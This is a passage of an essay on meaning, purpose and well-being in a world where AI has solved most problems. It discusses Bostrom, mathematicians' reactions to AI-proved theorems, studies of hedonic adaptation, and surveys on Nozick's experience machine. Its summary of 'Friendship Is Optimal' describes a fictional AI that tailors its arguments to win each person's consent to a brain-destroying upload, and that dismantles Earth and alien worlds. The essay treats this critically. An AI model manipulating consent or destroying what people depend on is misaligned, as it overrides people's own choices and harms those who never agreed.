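Yudkowsky's complaint seems to count against artificial purpose, since someone who takes up golf to have a goal is also attending to her own needs. Another of his readers replied that the reason someone adopts a purpose doesn't determine whether it is genuine. A man might become an altruist because he expects to enjoy it, and ten years later care about the people he helps for their own sake. This seems right, because a golfer halfway round the course is thinking about the ball, not her need for goals. A purpose she chose for her own benefit can therefore absorb her and use her abilities.

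It can't make her needed, though, and attempts to do that are strained. In one of Alexander's examples, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The sadness exists only to give the climber something to fix, and an AI could fix it sooner if the sad person would accept a cure. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky" and prefers the example of a team playing in the World Cup for a community that cares about the result. The community's wish didn't come from a shortage of purposes. The same is true of the grandmother's wish and the friend's gift, so an adopted purpose probably does more when it serves something people want anyway.

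Some of Bostrom's examples may not hold up either. Alexander points out that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly from your genes what you would lift in two years, contests would mostly test who never misses a training session. If people had robot bodies, the richest could buy the win. Similarly, a superintelligence might establish which religion is true, and going to church would then be a routine duty, like filing a tax return.

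Alexander likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the AI will not help, so that a climber who falls may die. But he asks what should happen if the climber lies in a crevasse shouting that she has changed her mind, and whether the law should allow zones with no safe word. He adds that arguing about such rules could give people a purpose, a possibility Bostrom barely discusses. Politics does well on the test above, because many people want their community to have good rules and to make those rules itself.

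### Is the trade worth it?

Bostrom is optimistic partly because great pleasure and beauty might compensate for less purpose. Hammerton objects that this depends on how much each good counts, which Bostrom doesn't explain. Suppose a life today scores 5 for pleasure and 5 for purpose, and a life in the solved world scores 10 and 1. If the two goods count equally, life in the solved world scores higher, 11 to 10. If purpose counts double, today's life scores higher, 15 to 12. Hammerton also says that Bostrom offers a theory on which meaning survives but doesn't defend it against rivals such as Metz's. So the book shows that a solved world could be good, but not that it would be better than a world that still needs people.

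Robin Hanson complains on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom writes for people like himself, whom Hanson describes as left-leaning academics in rich Western societies. Readers who value honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars would find little about these goals. Yet the goals may help Bostrom's case. Honour depends on what other people think of you, so a machine can't simply hand it over, and many people would want descendants of their own. Conquest is harder to allow, since it needs losers. Hanson also doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for so long, and he cares more about what far more capable creatures would do. These are reasons to be less interested in Bostrom's question, but they don't answer it.

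### Chess and Go after the machines

People kept playing chess after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members. Competitive video gaming has grown too, although computers can easily beat people at it. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites a forecast that its yearly revenue will reach nearly $11 billion by 2032.

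Chess is close to Bostrom's golf, because nobody needed the winning moves for anything and spectators want to watch people. Even so, some players of such games felt they had lost something when machines surpassed them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player he would still face something that could not be defeated. Membership figures don't count people like Lee, or those who never took up a game because a machine had mastered it.

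### What mathematicians said in 2026

Mathematics is a harder case than chess because people also want the answers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compared the November proof to a famous move AlphaGo made against Lee.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, wrote in September that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. If he proved another, it would be for enjoyment or edification. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that their nine-year-old taunted her about it. He thought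 she could take comfort in having been right that the conjecture was true, and in everyone else in her field now being in the same position.

A month later, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he feels satisfied, awestruck, disappointed that humans didn't get there first, and fatigued by "endless wonders". Later in November, three researchers published an algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, with main ideas from an AI. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he "wouldn't call" his drinking sad, "but just … *thirsty*". In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he writes that he would be happy to know the answer to another of his questions "with or without AI".

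Bostrom's golf example misses that people can choose a goal in a moment but can't decide to love it. The theorist Henry Yuen (2026) describes this difficulty in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. An OpenAI model had proved a theorem that his work as a graduate student had left open and that he had always meant to return to. He was in awe and hoped to learn from the proof, but he wouldn't trade away his years of struggle. He asks what he will do when AI has answered the handful of favourite problems he has thought about for 15 years, because "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem".

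The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) describes a doctoral student who got stuck on a step that ChatGPT then proved at the first attempt, and who wondered what the point of it all was. Buzzard himself wakes up excited about the future of his field. In *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology* (2026), shoubidouwah, an amateur, describes starting a topology textbook with pleasure on the day of the Riemann proof. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan says he enjoys finding an idea for himself even if others already know it, but feels an "additional happiness" when it seems new.

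Many mathematicians now stress understanding over proving. Neal McBurnett recounts in *After the heroes* (2026) that Terence Tao has argued for giving less credit to being first and more to digesting and explaining proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch, in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), want their profession to leave its "ownership culture" behind. Plenty needs explaining, since the Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of computer code that nobody has read through. But this work needs people only while machines explain proofs badly. In Bostrom's world machines would explain them perfectly, and mathematicians' only reason to seek understanding would be that they wanted it for themselves.

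These accounts show that wanting an answer is different from wanting to be the one who finds it, because Aaronson felt both satisfied and disappointed about the same theorem. They also rule out the predictions that everyone would give up and that nobody would mind. They can't show how common each reaction is, since they come from people who chose to write or whose colleagues wrote about them. Some of the distress also comes from fear for careers, which wouldn't exist in a solved world. The amateur had no career at stake and seems content, while Buzzard knows a postdoctoral researcher who is thinking of leaving the field. But Aaronson and Yuen, who are well established, feel a loss too.

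All of them also learned what to want when only people could prove theorems. Students who start now may never miss that, but their contentment could be either a sensible adjustment or a way of convincing themselves that what they can't have isn't worth wanting. Most of these writers were describing news only days or weeks old, so their testimony can't show whether the disappointment will last.

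## Does satisfaction wear off? Evidence on hedonic adaptation

Within a few years, the mathematicians who lost favourite problems to AI in 2026 may feel better, and people who move into a newly built paradise may feel no happier than before they arrived. Psychologists would attribute both changes to hedonic adaptation, which Pearce believes is quick and complete. If it is slow or partial, some improvements to people's surroundings will have a lasting effect on their happiness, and a designer needs to know which ones.

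### The treadmill and the lottery winners

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the idea of a hedonic treadmill in 1971, based on research on perception. Someone used to lifting light things finds a bag of potatoes heavy, but after a month of carrying sacks she finds it light, because her sense of a neutral weight has moved. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* how Brickman and Campbell applied this to pleasure. In their theory, a good thing pleases people only while it is better than their neutral level, and experiencing it raises that level, so people would need a constant supply of new good things to stay happy. Starting with a low neutral level would be an advantage, and Brickman and Campbell concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

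Brickman tested the theory with Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman in 1978. They interviewed 22 people who had won $50,000 to $1 million in the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people whom accidents had paralysed within the past year, and a control group of 22 people from the same area. Everyone gave ratings from 0 to 5.

| Group | Happiness now | Happiness before | Happiness expected in a couple of years | Pleasure in everyday activities |
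|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.77 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.82 | 3.32 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 2.96 | 4.41 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The paralysed accident victims in this study scored 0.86 points below the controls. Diener, Lucas and Scollon, in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, put the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. Brickman's team reported the difference, yet people often cite the study as proof that lottery winners end up no happier, and paralysed people no less happy, than anyone else. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, suggest that readers were misled by the team's next remark, that the victims still rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale.

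The result for the winners is uncertain. With two groups of 22, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so this study could easily have missed a real gain in happiness. The researchers also interviewed everyone only once, so they couldn't observe anyone adapting. The winners did report less pleasure in things like talking with a friend or hearing a joke. If people judge each experience against the best they have had, one huge win could make ordinary days seem dull.

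In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen proposed that people keep returning to a set point, a level of happiness that depends largely on their genes. They suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller. Twin studies show that happiness is partly heritable, but Diener and colleagues found that set points can move. In a 17-year German survey, 24% of people had a significantly different average level of happiness in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations. People also don't return to neutral, contrary to what Brickman and Campbell had supposed. Across the countries in the World Values Survey, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy.

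### Following the same people for years

Every year since 1984, the German Socio-Economic Panel has asked its members to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, so researchers can compare the same people's ratings before and after an event. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues) followed more than 24,000 members over 15 years and found that, on average, people reacted to marriage or bereavement and then drifted back towards their earlier level of satisfaction, though individuals differed a great deal.

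How quickly people adapted depended on the event. The boost from marriage disappeared within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover, and Diener and colleagues add that even then their recovery was not quite complete. Unemployment and disability did the most lasting damage. People certified by doctors as completely disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before, and they showed little sign of recovering in the seven years or so that researchers followed them.

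Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used over 130,000 yearly answers from the same panel and reached a conclusion closer to Brickman's. They compared each person with herself in other years, estimating separately how satisfied she was in the first year after an event, the second year, and so on. They concluded that people adapted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Unemployment was the exception, most clearly for men. But failing to find a lasting effect of the other five events does not show that there was none. Only 123 men in the sample had lost a wife, so a moderate permanent drop in their satisfaction would have been hard to detect.

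A return to the old level doesn't always mean that people have got used to something. As VoxEU's *Adaptation to life events* points out, marriage may really be more fun in its first few years, and someone in a wheelchair may become more satisfied because she has learned to use it well. The condition may also have ended. A worker who has found another job no longer has the problem that made her unhappy, and in 2008 almost half the divorced people in the German panel had a new partner. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* makes this correction to several of the classic findings:

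- **Marriage.** Many couples live together before the wedding, so their "before" ratings already include most of the benefit of being a couple. Between 2008 and 2016, Germans who stayed without a partner averaged 6.70 out of 10, while those who found one averaged about 7.3, the same as people who had one throughout. Happier people may find partners more easily, but this gain didn't fade.
- **Unemployment.** Satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and recovers when they find a job. Early evidence of permanent scars didn't hold up in better studies. The largest drop is in satisfaction with income, which supports Bostrom's view that losing a job hurts partly because of what goes with it.
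- **Disability.** Many of the people in these studies were old and in declining health, so their continued unhappiness tells us little about how a young person adjusts.

A 2014 study by Kathleen Bogart found that people born with a disability that limits their movement were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later. The number of years since then mattered less than whether they were born with it. Those born with a disability had formed their idea of a good life with it, while the others had to revise theirs. Similarly, in an AI's paradise, Stephen Grass's grandchildren, born on Mars, might be content with conditions he never gets used to.

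### Money and houses

The effects of winning a lottery are easier to isolate than those of marriage, because chance decides who wins. In 2018, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on a survey of more than 3,300 Swedish lottery players, taken 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with players who had the same chance of winning but won little or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking over time.

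The effect was small, however. Each extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.037 standard deviations, so at that rate raising it by half a standard deviation would take roughly $1.35 million. The effect on how happy people felt was even smaller, and the title of Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* accordingly refers to contentment rather than happiness. People tend to assess their circumstances when asked how satisfied they are, but they are more likely to report their mood when asked how happy they are, and money seems to change mood less.

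Better housing produced a similar split. In an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga studied extremely poor families, some of whom received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. According to Replication Index, the families who got houses became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but the entire gain disappeared within about 28 months. The usual explanation is that people assessing their life as a whole think about their relationships, work and health, and no longer think about having a sound roof. If so, the house still benefits them, but their overall rating doesn't reflect it. A hedonist would reply that a benefit nobody notices is no longer a benefit, but a family that sleeps dry and falls ill less often may be having better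 days without knowing why.

After three years, an AI that tracked only overall satisfaction would conclude that the houses were a waste, while one that tracked satisfaction with housing would build more.

### Changing standards for a seven

All these studies assume that a rating of 7 means the same thing each time a person gives it. Suppose you rate your life 7, your life improves, and five years later you rate it 7 again. You may have got used to the improvement. Or you may feel better than before but have raised your standard for an 8. Researchers call the second possibility rescaling.

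Prati and Senik write the difference as two formulas, in which *c* is a person's conditions and *e* is her expectations. The function *h* gives how satisfied she feels, and *f* turns that feeling into a number on the scale.

- On the treadmill, rating = *f*(*h*(*c*, *e*)). Higher expectations make her feel less satisfied.
- Under rescaling, rating = *f*(*h*(*c*), *e*). Higher expectations change only the number she gives.

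The ratings would be the same either way, so Prati and Senik also use memories. In 1959 Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964 another sample, asked where they had stood five years earlier, gave an average of 5.92. If people remember how they felt but rate it by their current standards, a life rated 6.58 in 1959 would be rated only 5.92 in 1964. Each point on the 1964 scale therefore stood for 6.58/5.92, or about 1.11 times as much satisfaction as in 1959, before any correction for faulty memory. Repeating this step up to 2008, and assuming that the worst possible life stayed equally bad, they find that Americans' average satisfaction in 2008 would be 17.2 on the 1959 scale. If the whole scale moved up instead of stretching, satisfaction roughly doubled.

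Both results put the average American of 2008 well above 10, the best life that people in 1959 could imagine for themselves, which is hard to believe. One likely reason is faulty memory. When Prati and Senik asked roughly 1,600 Americans to recall ratings they had given two weeks earlier, the recalled ratings were 0.12 too low on average, and the calculation assumes that this error is no bigger after five years. The economist Richard Easterlin offered a rival explanation for the low recalled ratings. People trying to recall how satisfied they were may think of their old income and judge it by what they now expect, in which case people on a hedonic treadmill would underrate their past too.

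Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses life events instead of memory to test whether the meaning of the satisfaction scale has changed. If losing a job hurts as much as it used to but each point on the scale now stands for more, the loss should lower people's ratings by fewer points. In about 650,000 answers from the German panel between 1991 and 2022, the average effect of five major events fell by about 35%. The effect of unemployment, for example, fell from about 0.6 points to 0.3. If the events still hurt or pleased people as much as before, a recent rating of about 7 would equal 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

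However, only the effects of unemployment, a new relationship and moving in with a partner shrank, while those of separation and a partner's death did not. A stretched scale should shrink all five, although the estimate for bereavement is so imprecise that Harrison can't rule out a large fall. Losing a job may also have actually become less painful. And because he compares one decade with another, his results can't show whether a changing scale causes the fading that researchers see in the years after a wedding.

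In *Why you should measure subjective changes*, Kaiser and Prati (2025) provide more direct evidence that ratings miss changes people notice. Among people in a British panel who gave the same satisfaction rating two years running, 37% also said they were more satisfied or less satisfied than a year before. Life events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variation when researchers asked about change directly. Some of that difference may arise because people report how they think a promotion or a divorce should have affected them.

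If people rescale their ratings, some improvements that seem to fade would still be doing them good, and some losses they seem to get over may still be hurting them. Someone who rates her life a 7 again after an accident may feel as bad as she did just after it, but have lowered her idea of a 10. Prati and Senik found that Ukrainians rated their lives about the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion, while their adjusted measure showed a substantial fall. A guardian AI that relied on the raw ratings would have concluded that the war had done no harm.

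### A simple model of rising expectations

Suppose the treadmill is real and a person's satisfaction is the gap between her conditions and her expectations. Each period, her expectations move a fraction *a* of the way towards her current conditions. If her life improves once by *J*, her satisfaction *t* periods later is *J*(1 − *a*)^*t*. If it improves by *g* every period, her satisfaction settles at *g*/*a*, where her expectations rise as fast as her conditions. The table uses *a* = 0.5.

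| Period | One improvement of 10 | An improvement of 1 every period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

In this model, satisfaction depends only on how fast life is improving, not on how good it already is. By the fourth period, the person whose life improves slowly is more satisfied than the one who got everything at once. After ten periods their conditions are identical, but only the person whose life improved slowly is still satisfied. This agrees with fun theory's claim that every life should keep getting better, and it explains why the improvement must never stop.

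Spreading improvements out doesn't by itself add any satisfaction, though. The single jump gives 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. Ten small steps also give 20, counting the satisfaction that lingers after the last step. Spreading them out helps only if large gaps are worth less per unit than small ones. For example, if the pleasure a person feels is the square root of the gap, the jump gives a total of about 10.8 and the ten steps about 16.8. So an argument for releasing good things slowly needs to assume diminishing returns as well as adaptation.

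The formula also suggests an alternative to endless growth. Halving *a* to 0.25 doubles the steady level of satisfaction from 2 to 4 without any faster improvement. A designer who could slow adaptation would need far less matter and energy than one who had to outrun it. (Pearce would go further and change the brain directly.)

Taken literally, the model would justify some terrible policies. It predicts that somebody whose misery eases a little every year is more satisfied than somebody who has always had an excellent life, so a designer could raise satisfaction by starting children off badly, as Brickman and Campbell's remark implied. But Diener and colleagues point out that people in rich countries with secure rights have for decades reported more satisfaction than people elsewhere, although their conditions changed little over that time. At least part of satisfaction must therefore depend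 on how good conditions are, and not only on how they are changing. If a tenth of it does, an improvement that at first adds 10 points of satisfaction ends up adding 1 permanently.

Three further omissions matter for a paradise:

- **A single rate.** If "nearly recovered" means that 90% of the effect has gone, recovery in two years means that *a* is about 0.68 a year, and recovery in eight years means about 0.25. For unemployment, *a* is close to zero for as long as it lasts.
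- **Foresight.** The model's people expect only what they have already experienced. People who learn that life improves by 1 every period will come to expect that as well, and the gap will close. Yudkowsky's suggestion that people shouldn't know exactly what is coming might keep some of it open.
- **Other people.** Brickman and Campbell thought that comparison with others was especially powerful. If everyone's life improves at the same rate, nobody gains on anyone else.

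The model also treats satisfaction as the only reason to improve anything, which Yudkowsky would reject.

### What slows adaptation

Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky argue that the happiness people gain from a good change fades because the change gives them fewer pleasant moments as time passes and because they begin to want more. They proposed that variety slows the loss of pleasant moments and that appreciation slows the growth in what people want. To test this in 2012, they followed 481 students for three months. Students who still appreciated the change and still had varied experiences because of it kept more of their initial gain. But the researchers didn't assign the changes, so students with better ones may have had more to appreciate.

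The clearest experiments on variety involve food. Barbara Rolls and colleagues found in 1981 that people ate about a third more when they got sandwiches with four different fillings than when every sandwich was the same. Rochelle Embling and colleagues combined many such experiments in 2021 and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Eating more is only a rough sign of enjoying more, and the effect lasts for one meal. Jordan Etkin and Cassie Mogilner reported in 2016 that people who did more varied things over a day were happier, but people who packed variety into an hour were less happy, because they felt they had got less done.

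Breaks also help. In six studies published in 2008, Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis showed that interrupting a pleasant experience, such as a massage or a song, made people enjoy it more, while interrupting an irritating noise made it worse. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn asked some volunteers to give up chocolate for a week and others to eat as much as they could. Those who had gone without savoured their next piece more and were in a better mood afterwards. These are small studies of brief pleasures, so they are better evidence for eating strawberries only in season than for spacing out discoveries over a thousand years.

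Researchers have measured appreciation more thoroughly, usually by asking people to list things they are grateful for. Don Davis and colleagues combined the results of these experiments in 2016. The gratitude groups scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in well-being than people who did some other activity, such as listing the day's events. They did no better than people who did another exercise meant to make them feel good, such as performing acts of kindness. If an AI trained everybody in gratitude, the benefit would probably be small and might fade as the exercise became routine.

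The pleasure of giving may wear off more slowly than the pleasure of spending on oneself. In a study reported in 2019, Ed O'Brien and Samantha Kassirer gave people five dollars a day for five days. Half had to spend it on themselves and half on somebody else, in the same way each time. Those who spent it on themselves enjoyed it less every day, while the enjoyment of those who spent it on others hardly changed. The study lasted less than a week, but its result fits the German finding that having a partner keeps people more satisfied long after the effect of the wedding has worn off.

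The panel studies best support the lesson that removing some harms, such as unemployment without income and severe disability, does lasting good, because the unhappiness they cause doesn't fade while they last. A designer would do well to remove these harms before arranging surprises. After that, the evidence favours changes that give people different things to do every week, such as friends or a demanding craft, over changes that become part of the background, such as a larger house. The evidence gives weaker support to fun theory's claim that life must improve for ever. The longest of these studies followed people with ordinary lifespans for about two decades, so they can't rule out that someone might stop appreciating the same friends after 400 years.

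Nelson and Meyvis found that people avoid breaks in pleasant experiences even though the breaks would increase their enjoyment. An AI designed to help people get the most out of music would therefore have to interrupt it against their wishes or persuade them to accept the breaks. People already choose such breaks for themselves when they keep a fast or save a dish for one day of the year. A designer could make arrangements like these easy to join and leave, and people who prefer to hear the song straight through would lose only a little pleasure.

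## Does it matter whether a happy life is real?

People can stay satisfied for decades with something false, as Ruth did with her husband's pretence, and an AI could give everyone a life like hers with less risk that they would find out. How long the satisfaction lasts doesn't settle whether such a life is good.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to suppose that neuropsychologists can give them any experience they like by stimulating their brains. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your head, unaware of the tank, and think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. Everyone else could plug in too, so you wouldn't have to stay outside to look after them. In a 1989 version, you plug in for life, friendly aliens provide the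 machines, and a random device can supply surprises.

Nozick expects people to refuse, and he gives three reasons:

- They want to do certain things, and having the experience of doing them isn't enough.
- They want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- They want to be open to contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

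He then imagines better machines. One would turn you into whatever sort of person you'd like to be, and another would produce in the real world any result you would have produced. He finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

If hedonism is true, you have no reason to refuse a machine that makes your life feel better. Most people think they do. Their view doesn't prove that reality is valuable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, because most people also value wealth, and someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't making a mistake. The better argument is that so many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it's worth caring about. Hedonists can still look for another explanation.

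Desire theorists can object that plugging in would frustrate most people's desire to live in the real world, but they have no objection if someone lacks that desire, as in Ruth's case. Nozick would still object, because he thinks a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it.

### The case for private worlds

A designer who took Nozick's complaints seriously could build a private virtual world instead. You would know it was virtual and make your own decisions, and the world would respond to them without a script.

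The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed something like this in *Personal Universes* (2019). An AI that serves everyone in one world has to combine conflicting wishes, and nobody knows how to do that fairly. If each person has a simulated universe, the AI only has to satisfy one person in each. Bostrom's two billionaires can both own the longest yacht in their own universes. Two people who each want the whole world to follow their own religion can both get their wish, which Bader thought impossible in a shared world. Even Hanson's would-be conquerors can have an empire without anyone outside it suffering.

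The claim that nobody suffers in the empire depends on whether the conquered people have minds. If they do, the conqueror is harming them, and if they don't, he is alone. People outside may also miss him. So private worlds can serve every taste, but they harm no one only if their characters can't suffer and nobody outside needs the people who leave.

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers defends virtual life by arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects. A virtual tree consists of processes in a computer, affects other things, and goes on existing when nobody looks at it. It isn't a plant, but a visitor who knows she is in a virtual world isn't deceived, because she doesn't think it is one. Some virtual things are also genuine examples of their kind. A virtual calculator really calculates, and friends who talk in a virtual room have really talked.

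Chalmers also responds to Nozick's complaint about man-made worlds. Most people already live in cities, which are man-made, and don't find their lives meaningless. He thinks life in a virtual world can in principle be as valuable as life outside one, though someone who cares about wild nature would lose something. His argument covers worlds where people act freely, and applies best to shared ones.

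| | Experience machine | Private virtual world | Shared virtual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you make real choices? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do you know where you are? | No | Yes, unless the designer hides it | Yes, unless the designer hides it |
| Do your choices affect anyone else? | No | Only if the characters have minds | Yes |
| Does anyone else share it? | No | Only if the characters have minds | Yes |

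Nozick imagined everyone floating in the same tank, each receiving a matching part of one illusion. He found this less objectionable, but still objectionable. Those people would still believe something false about where they are, and he thought that people on the machine wouldn't really choose anything. People in a shared world of Chalmers's kind aren't deceived about where they are, and they make real choices. If Ruth and some true friends moved to a virtual island, she would lack real sand and sea, but not the things whose absence made her original life seem sad.

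De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, cites Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users share the world with many other people, so their contentment supports Chalmers's view better than it supports the claim that reality doesn't matter. It is also little evidence of whether they would be content alone.

### "Friendship Is Optimal"

Iceman's "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012) is a long fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. A game developer called Hanna builds an AI, CelestAI, to run an online game set in the cartoon's world of Equestria. She gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies" and forbids it to alter anyone's mind without consent. CelestAI becomes a superintelligence and learns to copy human brains into the game, where people live on as ponies. Copying destroys the original brain.

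CelestAI puts people who emigrate into worlds tailored to them. A student called David becomes Light Sparks, a unicorn who studies magic. CelestAI gives him problems that are hard enough to interest him and companions who suit him. He knows where he is and makes his own decisions, so Nozick's complaints about doing nothing and being nobody don't apply to him.

CelestAI needs people's agreement to copy them, so it tries to persuade each person with arguments it has learned from their play will work on them. As more people leave, society on Earth falls apart, which gives the rest less reason to stay. CelestAI eventually takes the planet apart for material to run Equestria on, and does the same to alien worlds whose inhabitants don't fit its definition of a human.

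Some readers of the story would happily emigrate, while others think it's a horror story. Part of the disagreement is about whether Light Sparks is David. If a copy of your brain isn't you, CelestAI has killed nearly everyone, and they agreed only because they misunderstood the offer. Readers who think the copy is you believe she rescued people from old age and death.

They also disagree about consent. CelestAI chooses arguments for their effect, as Wales's Authority chose its words. If one fails, it can try another. Hanna's rule stops CelestAI from forcing people into Equestria, but it gives them little protection from an AI that can nearly always get them to say yes.

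Readers who judge Equestria by Light Sparks's life are likely to find it close to paradise, while those who judge it by everything CelestAI destroys will find it monstrous, since the aliens never had a choice. Someone who wants friendship as a human being can't have it there, because Hanna put ponies in the goal. These disagreements would remain even if every reader agreed with Chalmers that Equestria is a real place, so the story isn't much of a test of whether reality matters.

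### How people answer Nozick's question

Nozick guessed that most people would refuse the experience machine, but he didn't test this. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored part of the story, for example by doubting that the machine would work. Some cited responsibilities to others, which Nozick tells readers to set aside. A hedonist could refuse for either reason. She might even stay out to maximise total pleasure, if she could persuade two other people to plug in.

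In 2010 De Brigard reversed the experience machine choice by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine they were already plugged in. In the scenario, they learn that someone connected their brain by mistake and that their whole life has been a computer program. They can stay and forget what they learned, or go back to their real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those told nothing about their real life chose to leave. Only 13% left if told they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% if told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person.

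De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias, and the Monaco group is his best evidence. The artist's life is both real and very pleasant, so people who value either reality or pleasure had reason to leave, yet half the group stayed. But status quo bias can't explain why the other students left, since it favors staying. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) reports that 59% stayed when De Brigard added a warning that life outside was "not at all like" the life they knew. About four in ten therefore still gave up everything familiar for an unknown life. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but many probably just wanted the truth.

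The prison result is less dramatic than it looks, because people who prefer the machine to a prison cell may still care a lot about reality. Nozick said he was not asking whether the machine is better than "extremely dire alternatives".

Weijers tried to remove the pull of the familiar from both sides. He described a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. About 55% of the students thought the machine was better for him. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the shift of about 40 percentage points from Nozick's version into three steps:

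- Rewriting the offer to remove distractions moved 16 points.
- Asking about a stranger's life instead of the student's own moved 12.
- Splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality moved another 12.

Only the last step isolates the status quo, although choosing for a stranger probably also weakens people's attachment to the life they have.

The philosopher Basil Smith (2011) thought De Brigard had missed a good reason to stay, because leaving means losing everyone you know. When Smith asked a more varied group in two countries and emphasised that they would have to start again, 71% said they would stay. However, the people they would be staying for had turned out to be programs.

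Weijers then tested how much relationships matter. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine with improved versions of their favourite people but nobody real, and 42% thought accepting was best for them. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% would accept. So much of what people value in reality seems to be the particular people in it. Nozick could agree, since someone who wants her actual sister rather than an improved copy cares about what is real. But a shared virtual world would let her keep her sister.

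People's willingness to accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is produced. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 71% of people refused the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences and 89% would take one that improved their overall functioning. People who take the experience pill still see the world as it is, so it is closer to Pearce's plan than to Nozick's tank. People seem to mind a change of mood less than losing contact with the real world. They do object to a life of nothing but pleasure. When Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which everyone is on a machine that produces constant pure pleasure, only 5.3% thought it was worth aiming for.

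Guido Löhr (2018) found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others ignored the terms of the story or added to them. One philosopher objected that a girlfriend would be sad. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, 77% of philosophers said they wouldn't enter the machine and 13% said they would. Many of them had presumably learned the standard answer as students, so this majority adds little to the evidence from everyone else.

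### What survives status quo bias

Boris's choice can't settle the argument about hedonism, because the machine offers him far more pleasure than reality does. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone might value reality and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy in either life. Seventy-three chose the real one. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

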